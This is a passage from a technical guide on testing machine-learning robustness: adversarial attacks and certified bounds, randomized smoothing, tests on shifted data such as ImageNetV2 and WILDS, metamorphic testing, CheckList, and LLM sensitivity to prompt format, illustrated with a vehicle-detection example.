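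Training against a weak search can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a model trained against a search that takes a single large step. On CIFAR-10, it classified 84.89% of the unaltered photographs correctly but 0.00% under a stronger attack at 8/255. Another model scored 51.31% against 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% against AutoAttack, which combines several searches. Testing that model with projected gradient descent alone would have overstated its robustness by almost nine points, and perhaps by more.

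AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, contains four searches (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different loss functions. The third looks for a small change that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so obfuscated gradients don't stop it. The tester has no settings to adjust, so poorly chosen settings can't weaken the attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

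RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to test image classifiers from many research groups. In late 2020, four proposed defences on the leaderboard had clean accuracy between 89 and 94% but classified at most 1.35% of images correctly under attack. The leaderboard cannot standardise adaptive attacks, which an expert designs for one particular defence, so it accepts only the kinds of model on which AutoAttack should be reliable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, still invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, to keep developers from building defences that defeat only AutoAttack.

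*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 leaderboard entries with ordinary models and reports that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The table below combines its figures with those from the 2020 leaderboard. All are for CIFAR-10, with input changes of up to 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
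| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Leader in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

On ImageNet, the top-ranked model correctly classifies 78.80% of unaltered photographs and 62.12% of photographs attacked with changes of up to 4/255. Models have improved slowly, and under attack the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about 20% of the photographs it classifies correctly when unaltered.

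Better searches may lower such scores further. One kind of attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents a search of this kind that lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 to 13.9 points more than an earlier one, with the same number of attempts.

AutoAttack is less useful for the models that most teams build, because it brings nearly every model without special training below 10% accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore uses a milder test to compare such models. A team can also try smaller limits on the input change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) measures accuracy at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255, which gives a curve instead of a single score.

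### Proving that no damaging change exists

A search can find inputs that make a model fail, but only a proof covering every input within the limit can show that none exist. The Department of Defense recommends using such formal methods, where they can be applied, to calculate bounds on a trained model's worst errors.

The simplest proof follows ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take the toy network again at (0.6, 0.4), now with a limit of 0.1. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum, and so $h_1$, lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Their difference, and so $h_2$, lies between 0 and 0.4. The score can't be lower than the smallest $h_1$ minus the largest $h_2$ minus 0.3:

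$$s \ge 0.8 - 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$$

The score is always positive, so no change of up to 0.1 can make the network miss the truck. Such a guarantee is called a certified bound.

With a limit of 0.15, the same calculation gives 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.1, which doesn't prove that the network is safe. The network is safe here, since its lowest possible score is 0.2. The bound is too low because the calculation combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$. No single input can produce both, because $h_1$ is smallest when $x_1$ is at its lowest value and $h_2$ is largest when $x_1$ is at its highest. For this input, interval bounds can prove safety only for limits below 0.125, while the network is safe for any limit below 0.25.

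One remedy is to split the range and prove each part separately:

- If $x_1$ is between 0.45 and 0.6, the score is at least 0.7 − 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05.
- If $x_1$ is between 0.6 and 0.75, the score is at least 0.85 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05.

Both are positive, so the network is safe at 0.15 after all. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of plain numbers, so that $x_1$ can cancel out. The strongest tools combine formulas with splitting. But a network with thousands of inputs and intermediate values may need so many splits that the tool runs out of time.

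### What verification tools can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared such tools every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. The tool has to prove that the condition holds for every allowed input or find one that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 groups of tasks in the main track, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.

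The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool, which runs projected gradient descent and then computes bounds once without splitting, found 1,007 violations but only 544 proofs. So a basic search finds most of the known violations, and the more elaborate methods are mainly useful for proofs.

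The networks vary enormously in size:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images into 100 types | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

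The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because that network appears in only 18 tasks, and some of them allow only one pixel to change. Many of the other networks are scaled-down versions of practical designs. The transformers have two or three layers, and the object detector works on images of 52 by 52 pixels with a much smaller network than the original.

The 94% is also a share of selected tasks, and a tool can settle a task by finding a failure. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the model is correct and provably stays correct, is a better guide to what a developer might get. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers from recent research that were trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best of them had a clean accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%. The tool ran out of time on 1.34% of the images, so the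 network's worst-case accuracy lies between 35.5% and about 36.8%. This range is much tighter than a search can give, but the network is far less accurate than the RobustBench leader. For a wider network at 2/255, the tool left 14.33% of images undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

Verification tools can also be wrong. The 2026 competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Some tasks contain hidden violations to catch tools that claim false proofs. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many proofs treat numbers as exact while computers store them with limited precision. A team that relies on a proof should run a second tool on the same task.

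### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that needs only a network's answers, so it can be used on networks too large to analyse internally. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. The robustness guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the original model.

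Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The vote stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the model answers "truck" for 90% of the noisy copies and "no vehicle" for 10%. The two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

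$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

The formula works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the "truck" copies from the others. With 90% of the copies on the "truck" side, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from that boundary, a distance of 0.64. The vote can change only if the centre crosses the boundary.

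The tester has to estimate the 90% from a sample. If the model answers "truck" for 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least about 0.867. The radius then shrinks to about 0.56, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The small detector in the previous section takes 60 milliseconds per image, so 1,000 runs take a minute for each photograph. When no answer is clearly the most common, the procedure can return no answer, and a runtime monitor could pass the photograph to a person.

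Unlike the 8/255 limit, the radius measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 steps out of 255 to a single colour value, or less than half a step to each value if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph. More noise can give a larger radius, but the model then has to recognise trucks that are partly hidden by the noise.

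### Does a limit on pixel values describe anything real?

Many real disturbances lie far outside these limits. If the camera's view of a white truck on dark asphalt shifts by one pixel, the values along the truck's edge may change by 200 steps out of 255, though a person would hardly see the difference. A cloud that darkens the picture by 20% lowers a bright pixel by 40 steps. A proof at 8/255 covers neither change, and the coordinated changes it does cover almost never happen by chance. If nobody attacks the model, a high score on RobustBench is therefore not direct evidence that the model can cope with camera vibration.

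MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a more modest reason for testing small changes, which is to check how smoothly the model responds and reveal possible weaknesses. This is reasonable during development, but a model can be very sensitive to changes that no real disturbance would produce.

A stronger reply is to define the limit by the disturbance itself. The aircraft networks in the competition take five measurements of the aircraft's situation, so a range of inputs is a range of real situations. In another group of tasks, a network estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part while up to 16 sensor readings vary by 5 to 40%. Proofs make the most sense when, as in these tasks, there are few inputs and each has a physical meaning.

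Images are harder. One group of competition tasks uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves. The smallest rotations are 0.00025 degrees, or about 4 microradians, compared with 20 to 70 microradians for the aircraft vibration in the previous section's example. The tasks let each pixel vary over its range independently of the others, so they include pictures that no camera could take. A proof still holds for the real pictures, but a violation may be a false alarm because it may come from one of the impossible ones.

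Searching is still the practical way to test most image models against physical disturbances. When only two or three settings vary, such as haze and tilt, the tester doesn't need gradients. A coarse grid followed by a finer search around the worst points is often enough, although it proves nothing about the points it skips.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Training a model to resist worst-case changes usually makes it less accurate on unaltered data. Some patterns in photographs are useful for classification but so faint that a small change can reverse them. To withstand such changes, a model must stop relying on these patterns, so it loses the accuracy they provided.

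Bunzel measured the loss by comparing robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. The average gap was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The ordinary ImageNet models came from an older training recipe, so the loss may be larger compared with the best current recipe. Bunzel also took the figures for the ordinary models from published results rather than from new runs under identical conditions.

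The July 2026 leader has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, below the 99.5% that the best ordinary models reach. It comes close to the 94.78% of the ordinary model in the table above, but it is a much larger network. Its method, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), takes a finished robust model and adds a filter that suppresses small variations in the model's internal values. *MeanSparse* reports more robustness without a loss of clean accuracy, but the comparison is with a model that had already been through adversarial training.

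The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the chosen limit. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, models trained with one method had a clean accuracy of 89.0% when trained for changes of 2/255, 85.7% for 4/255, 79.8% for 8/255 and 71.1% for 12/255. A team that needs protection only against very small changes can keep most of its model's accuracy. The average loss has also shrunk on ImageNet, where the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

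If worst-case training lowered the vehicle model's accuracy by eight points, the model would make 80 more mistakes in every 1,000 clear photographs. That is a lot of extra mistakes to accept for resistance to pixel changes that hardly ever occur without an attacker, unless the training also helps with haze or vibration. A team can still run worst-case tests without this training. The developers can search for failures in an ordinary model, look at the photographs where it fails most easily and collect more training data like them.

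## Testing on data from other places, times and sensors

Simulated disturbances and worst-case searches cover only changes that someone has defined in advance. When the vehicle model's aircraft moves from farmland to a snowy region, the light, shadows, roads and types of truck may all change at once. A tester who writes functions for snow and low sun may not think of the tarpaulins that drivers there put over their loads, but photographs taken in the region will show the tarpaulins.

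*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Lighting, camera angle, background, vegetation and the mix of species differ from one trap to the next. Testing across traps is realistic, but it can't separate the causes of a failure as artificial changes can, so Koh and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test. They also warn that a model that copes with artificial corruptions may still fail on a new dataset.

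### What can change

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for each input the same. For example, snow makes the photographs look different, but the correct label for a truck is still "truck".

Label shift is a change in how common each class is. Suppose the model detects 90% of trucks and raises a false alarm on 5% of photographs without one. If half of the photographs show a truck, 95% of its alarms are right. On a remote road where only 2% show one, 27% of its alarms are right, and the operator would probably stop trusting it, even though it misses trucks and raises false alarms at the same rates as before.

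In concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer changes. For example, the operator may decide to count a parked trailer without a cab as a vehicle. The photographs look the same, but some of the old labels are now wrong.

These shifts need different remedies. Developers need photographs of snow to address the first, but for the remote road they may only have to raise the confidence required for an alarm. For the trailers, they have to correct the labels and retrain. Real changes often mix all three, so it can help to vary one deliberately. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tests a method on unaltered data from new camera traps, then again with the species frequencies changed as well.

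### Building the test

The easiest way to get shifted data is to split existing data by source. If a team has aerial photographs from 12 sites, it can train on eight, use two to choose between candidate models and test on the last two. A random split would put neighbouring frames from the same flight in both the training and test sets, so a model could score well by memorising a particular road. The team can also split data by sensor or by period. When splitting by period, it should train on the earlier data and test on the later data, to match real use.

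Two test sites are very few, even with thousands of photographs from each. Suppose the model scores 90, 84 and 69% at three unfamiliar sites. The average is 81%, but its standard error is about 6 points because the sites differ so much, and more photographs from the same three sites would hardly reduce that error. MIT Lincoln Laboratory mentions a form of cross-validation in which developers retrain the model several times, leaving out a different category of data each time. Leaving out each of 12 sites in turn gives 12 results instead of two.

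If the existing data doesn't include the change, such as a new camera, someone has to collect new data. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) points out that several independent datasets support only limited conclusions if they are too similar or if nobody can say how they differ. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions tested are part of the claim, so extending a result from farmland in summer to other conditions requires more evidence.

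The tester also needs a fair comparison, because trucks may be harder to see on snow even for a model that trained on snow. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to compare two models on the same shifted test set, one trained only on the old data and the other on an equally large mixture that includes the new source. Suppose the vehicle model gets 92% right on farmland and 78% on snow, while a model trained on both gets 84% on snow. Of the 14-point drop, about 6 points come from the lack of snow in training and 8 from the harder task. The split is approximate because a model that learns both landscapes may do worse on snow than one trained on snow alone. The comparison also uses up labelled photographs from the new source, which are often scarce.

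### ImageNetV2: repeating the recipe

Accuracy can fall on new test data even when the people collecting it try to change nothing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could.

For the new ImageNet set, called ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the makers of ImageNet had done, for photographs uploaded in a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids included some original ImageNet photographs, so they could estimate selection frequencies for the old set too. For each of the 1,000 classes, they drew ten new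 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, and they removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed.

Chance can't explain such a drop, because with 10,000 photographs the sampling error is at most about one point either way. Overfitting to the old test set is also an unlikely explanation. Researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on that set, so if overfitting were the cause, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than the older ones, although Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that affected every model equally.

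That left some difference between the photographs themselves. To look for it, Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, with different rules for selection frequency:

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only photographs with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
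| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from Flickr and had checked labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models did not generalize to slightly harder images, and that small details of how people select test images have a large effect on scores. On CIFAR-10, they tested people on the images that the models most often misclassified, and people were about as accurate on the new images as on the old ones.

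Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that most of the ImageNet drop came from an error in the matching. Selection frequencies are noisy when only about ten workers judge each picture, so the same measured frequency can reflect different true frequencies, on average, in different collections.

Suppose some pictures are hard, with a true selection frequency of 60%, and others are easy, with 80%. Three quarters of the Flickr candidates are hard, but only one quarter of the ImageNet photographs are, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered them. Among pictures that exactly eight of ten workers selected, hard pictures, which scored above their true frequency by chance, make up 55% of the Flickr candidates and 12% of the ImageNet photographs. The average true frequency of these selected pictures is 69% for Flickr and 78% for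 ImageNet, although every one has a measured frequency of 80%.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 workers per picture. The old photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had found 71% and 73%. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

If this correction is right, most of the drop came from pictures that people also found harder to recognise, so ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence that models fail when nothing important has changed. The models still got those pictures wrong, though. A team that selects new test photographs by noisy ratings can easily make the same mistake and end up with a harder set. It can check for this by having people rate both sets again after the selection, because the ratings used for matching will always appear to match.

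### WILDS: ten real shifts

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets whose test data comes from different sources, periods or groups than most of the training data. Koh and colleagues chose the datasets with specialists in each field.

One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, and the model must identify the animal in each from a list of 182 species. The test traps don't appear in the training data. The score balances missed animals against false identifications for each species and then averages over the species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. An ordinary model scored 47.0 on new photographs from familiar traps and 31.0 on photographs from unfamiliar ones. Koh and colleagues divided the traps at random, so the two groups should be about equally difficult.

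In FMoW, a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The model trains on images from before 2013, and its score is its accuracy on images from 2016 onwards in the worst of five world regions. A model trained only on the earlier images scored 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for one whose training data included some of the later images. Average accuracy can hide a large drop in one region. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) examined three models that were all about 60% accurate on the earlier period. On later images, their accuracy fell by 7% on average, but by 30% on images from Africa.

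Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts. None of them beat ordinary training on FMoW, and only one did on iWildCam, by 1.8 points. All these models are from around 2020, so their results are little guide to how well current models perform. WILDS also can't show how often real shifts hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops. They left out others, including one on recognising objects from cars in new locations, where the shift made no appreciable difference.

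Researchers were still using and extending WILDS in 2025 and 2026. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses FMoW and two other WILDS datasets to test a way of evaluating deployed classifiers. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds unfamiliar classes to iWildCam and FMoW, so a model has to recognise known species at new camera traps and also detect species that were not in its training data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) gathers 29 shifted datasets, including ImageNetV2 and several sets of corrupted images, to test methods that predict a model's accuracy on new data. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides FMoW into 25 countries or regions because whole continents vary too much internally.

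### Measuring how far apart two datasets are

To plot a robustness curve for shifted data, a tester can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance between datasets. If category $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the data in use and $q_i$ of the training data, the divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose 90% of the training photographs show farmland and 10% show snow, but the aircraft will spend half its time over each. Then

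$$D = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

If the two shares were equal in both datasets, the result would be zero. With only 1% snow in training it would be 1.61, and with none it would be infinite, even if the model handled snow well.

The divergence also depends on the direction. The same example gives 0.37 when measured from the training data to the data in use, so testers have to report which direction they used. A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't account for what the categories mean. If 10% of the trucks in training were blue and half of those in use are blue, the divergence is again 0.51, though the colour may not affect the model at all. Nobody knows the probability of each possible photograph, so the tester has to work with recorded properties or with features that a network extracts. *OT on the Map* uses a different measure, optimal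 transport, which is based on how far the points of one dataset would have to move to match the other. This stays finite when the datasets have no category in common, but the tester has to choose how to measure the distance between points.

Another approach is to list which combinations of conditions the training data contains. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe a measure called combinatorial coverage, which is the share of all possible combinations of a given size that appear at least once. Suppose the team records three properties of each photograph, and its training data contains these four kinds:

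| Ground | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Midday | Old |
| Farmland | Midday | New |
| Farmland | Dusk | Old |
| Snow | Midday | Old |

Each of the three pairs of properties has four possible combinations of values, which makes 12 in total. The data contains nine, so the coverage is 0.75. The missing combinations are snow at dusk, snow with the new camera, and dusk with the new camera. Each individual condition appears somewhere in the data, so a list of conditions would not have revealed these gaps.

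To compare two datasets, the tester calculates the share of combinations in one that the other lacks. If the aircraft will fly with the old camera over farmland at midday and over snow at midday and dusk, its photographs will contain seven pairs of conditions. The training data lacks only one of the seven, snow at dusk, so the share is one seventh and the team knows to photograph snow at dusk next.

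Lanus and Freeman report some evidence that these gaps matter. A model trained to find aircraft in images of Southern California lost accuracy in Northern California, but a model trained on the north lost none in the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern combinations than the southern images covered of the northern ones. In another experiment, adding a few images chosen to fill the gaps raised accuracy more than adding the same number of randomly chosen images.

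Coverage only measures whether a combination is present. One photograph of snow at dusk among a million would count as coverage, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence would still be large if such photographs were common in use. The team must first divide continuous properties such as haze into categories, and the result depends on which properties it records. Lanus and Freeman describe finding the relevant properties by training each model without one combination and checking whether it does worse on that combination. For aircraft detection in satellite images, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both missed aircraft and false alarms, but the maximum viewing angle affected neither. The method requires a new training run for each combination, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

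### Finding the worst groups in existing data

A tester can calculate, without new photographs, how the model would perform if the conditions where it makes the most errors became more common. Suppose the test photographs fall equally into five conditions, with error rates of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20%. The mean error rate is 10%. It rises to 16% for the worst 40% of the population, which is the last two conditions, and to 20% for the worst 20%, which is the last condition alone.

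Li and colleagues define this measure for any share $\alpha$ of the population:

$$W_\alpha = \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big]$$

Here $Z$ is the recorded conditions, $\mu(Z)$ is the error rate under those conditions, and $Q$ can be any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The maximum is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst-performing share $\alpha$ of the population, as in the example.

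A team can also set the highest error rate it will accept and find the smallest share of the test photographs at which every mix of conditions stays within that limit. For a limit of 15%, that share is about 46% here. Some mixes that make up a smaller share have error rates above 15%.

With many properties, there may be only one photograph for each combination, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Selecting the photographs the model got wrong doesn't help, since a model with 10% errors will always be wrong on its worst 10%. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the error from the conditions, then correct the result for that model's own mistakes. They tried this on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Four types of model performed about equally well, but for the worst 5% of patients the prediction loss was up to six times the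 average.

The worst mix of data may also be impossible in practice. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which, in the unrestricted worst case, doctors order a test for every healthy patient and no sick ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the tester hold some properties of the data fixed. Suppose the model's error rates are 4% on farmland at midday, 8% on farmland at dusk, 12% on snow at midday and 20% on snow at dusk, all equally common. The worst half of the data is all snow, with an error rate of 16%. If the aircraft's route is fixed and only the flying hours can change, the worst half is the dusk data from both landscapes, with an error rate of 14%.

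Small groups give uncertain results. If the worst of the five conditions has 200 photographs, its 20% error rate is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), some groups of patients were too small to show whether one model was better than another. Picking the worst group after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate how bad it is.

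Reweighting also assumes that the model's error rate under each condition stays the same. A new camera could change all five rates. If nobody recorded a property that matters, such as dirt on the lens, the method may miss the group it affects. Reweighting can't evaluate situations that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that an emergency department's records can't contain. Similarly, if none of the photographs show snow, the model could miss half of the trucks in snow, even though no reweighting of the five conditions would give an error rate above 20%.

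## Testing rules about how outputs should respond, including in language models

Photographs from a new region are of little use for measuring accuracy until someone has labelled them. If the vehicle model counts vehicles, a person must first count them in each photograph, which is slow for a crowded car park and introduces mistakes. Software testers face the same problem with programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.73 can still check that a program for calculating sines gives the same result for 0.73 and π − 0.73. If the two results clearly differ, the program has a fault.

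In metamorphic testing, testers state in advance how the output should respond to a change in the input, then make the change and compare the two outputs. They don't need labels if they only check whether the output obeys the rule. Arif and colleagues, who estimate the effect of combined disturbances from simpler tests, treat blur, rotation and word replacement as examples of such changes. Their score uses labels because it counts the inputs on which the model stays correct.

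### Three rules for a model that counts vehicles

A rule can require the output to stay the same, to rise or to fall:

- If the tester mirrors the photograph, the count should stay the same.
- If the tester pastes a truck onto an empty stretch of road, the count should rise by one.
- If the tester blacks out the right half of the photograph, the count should fall, or stay the same if that half was empty.

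If a model counts seven vehicles in a photograph and nine in its mirror image, at least one count is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. If 60 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs break the rule that mirroring shouldn't change the count, the model has made at least 60 errors on the 2,000 images.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model can be stable and still wrong, like the one that never detects white trucks on snow. A model that answers "five" to every photograph obeys the mirror rule, and testers can detect its fault only with the other two rules. Testers therefore need some rules under which the output must change as well as rules under which it must stay the same, and they still need some labelled photographs.

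### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, adapted these ideas to models that process text. CheckList is a method, with software, for planning tests as a table. Each row is an ability the model should have, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple examples with known answers. For instance, a model that rates sentiment should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative.
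- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output the same, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output a known way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

The second and third types come from metamorphic testing and work on unlabelled text. To produce many cases, the tester turns a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" into a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun. Five negations, eight verbs and 20 nouns give 800 sentences. The software uses a language model to suggest words for the slots, and the tester sorts them.

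Google's commercial sentiment service changed its output in 20.8% of cases in the test with place names. The test dates from November 2019, so it doesn't show how the service behaves now. A directional test also needs a tolerance. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when the sentiment score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1, and a smaller tolerance would have produced more failures.

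In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### Changing the layout of a prompt

Small changes to a prompt, the text a user gives a language model, include paraphrases, typos, reordered answer options and new layouts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied layout alone. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts by changing capitals, spaces, line breaks, the numbering of options and the punctuation after words such as "Passage" and "Answer". They then compared layouts on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5.

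Their measure, the spread, is the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. They also searched among 320 layouts. Running every layout on 1,000 examples would have taken 320,000 runs per task, so they used 40,000, half to search for the best layout and half to search for the worst, focusing on the layouts that looked most likely to be each. The median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The largest was 87.6 points, for LLaMA-2-70B on one task. The 76-point spread in the paper's abstract is for the smaller LLaMA-2-13B.

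A layout that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. When one layout beat a second on one model, the same layout won on another model only 56 to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who switched between these models would have had to test the layouts again.

These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The figures also depend on how Sclar and colleagues scored the answers.

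### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability ranking, which counts the model's most probable valid option as its answer. They also used prefix matching, which requires the model's text to begin with the expected answer. Either method can mark a model wrong even if it would have given the right answer in its own words.

The choice of scoring method can reverse the effect of a formatting change. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under probability ranking but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% under prefix matching.

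*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring causes much of the sensitivity that earlier work reported. Hua and colleagues gave seven models six sets of questions in 12 templates each. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the answers by the usual rigid methods, then had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

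Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25 to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also stayed nearly the same across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. For mathematics problems, rules that recognise equivalent expressions were about as stable as the judge, so a careful rule can be enough.

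To address the same weakness in probability scoring, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each answer option by its most probable paraphrase, so that an option doesn't lose merely because of unusual phrasing. This brought models' scores on English and Spanish versions of the same questions closer together.

The objection probably applies to a good part of the spread that Sclar and colleagues found. They report that, under prefix matching, accuracy was closely tied to how often a model gave any valid option. Only rescoring the original answers would show how much of the spread would remain.

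For a developer, though, an answer in the wrong form can be a failure. If the software that receives the answer accepts only a single letter, "The answer is B" will break it, although an operator reading the same answer on a screen would understand it. Testers should therefore score answers based on how the finished system will use them.

Hua and colleagues' objection does not explain one of their own results. They took 50 questions from each of the six sets and had people mark one model's answers under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The share was 88% for one set of short factual questions but only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues read this as evidence of stability, but for the other 27% of questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template, even with people marking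 the answers. Such changes don't show up in average accuracy when they cancel out.

Model rankings were not always stable either. On GPQA Diamond, the average rank correlation for the four open models was only 0.50, even with the judge.

### Reporting results for ten wordings

Suppose a team asks a model the same 1,000 questions in ten wordings and gets these (invented) accuracies:

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
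|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 81% | 88% | 78% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 83% | 88% | 85% |

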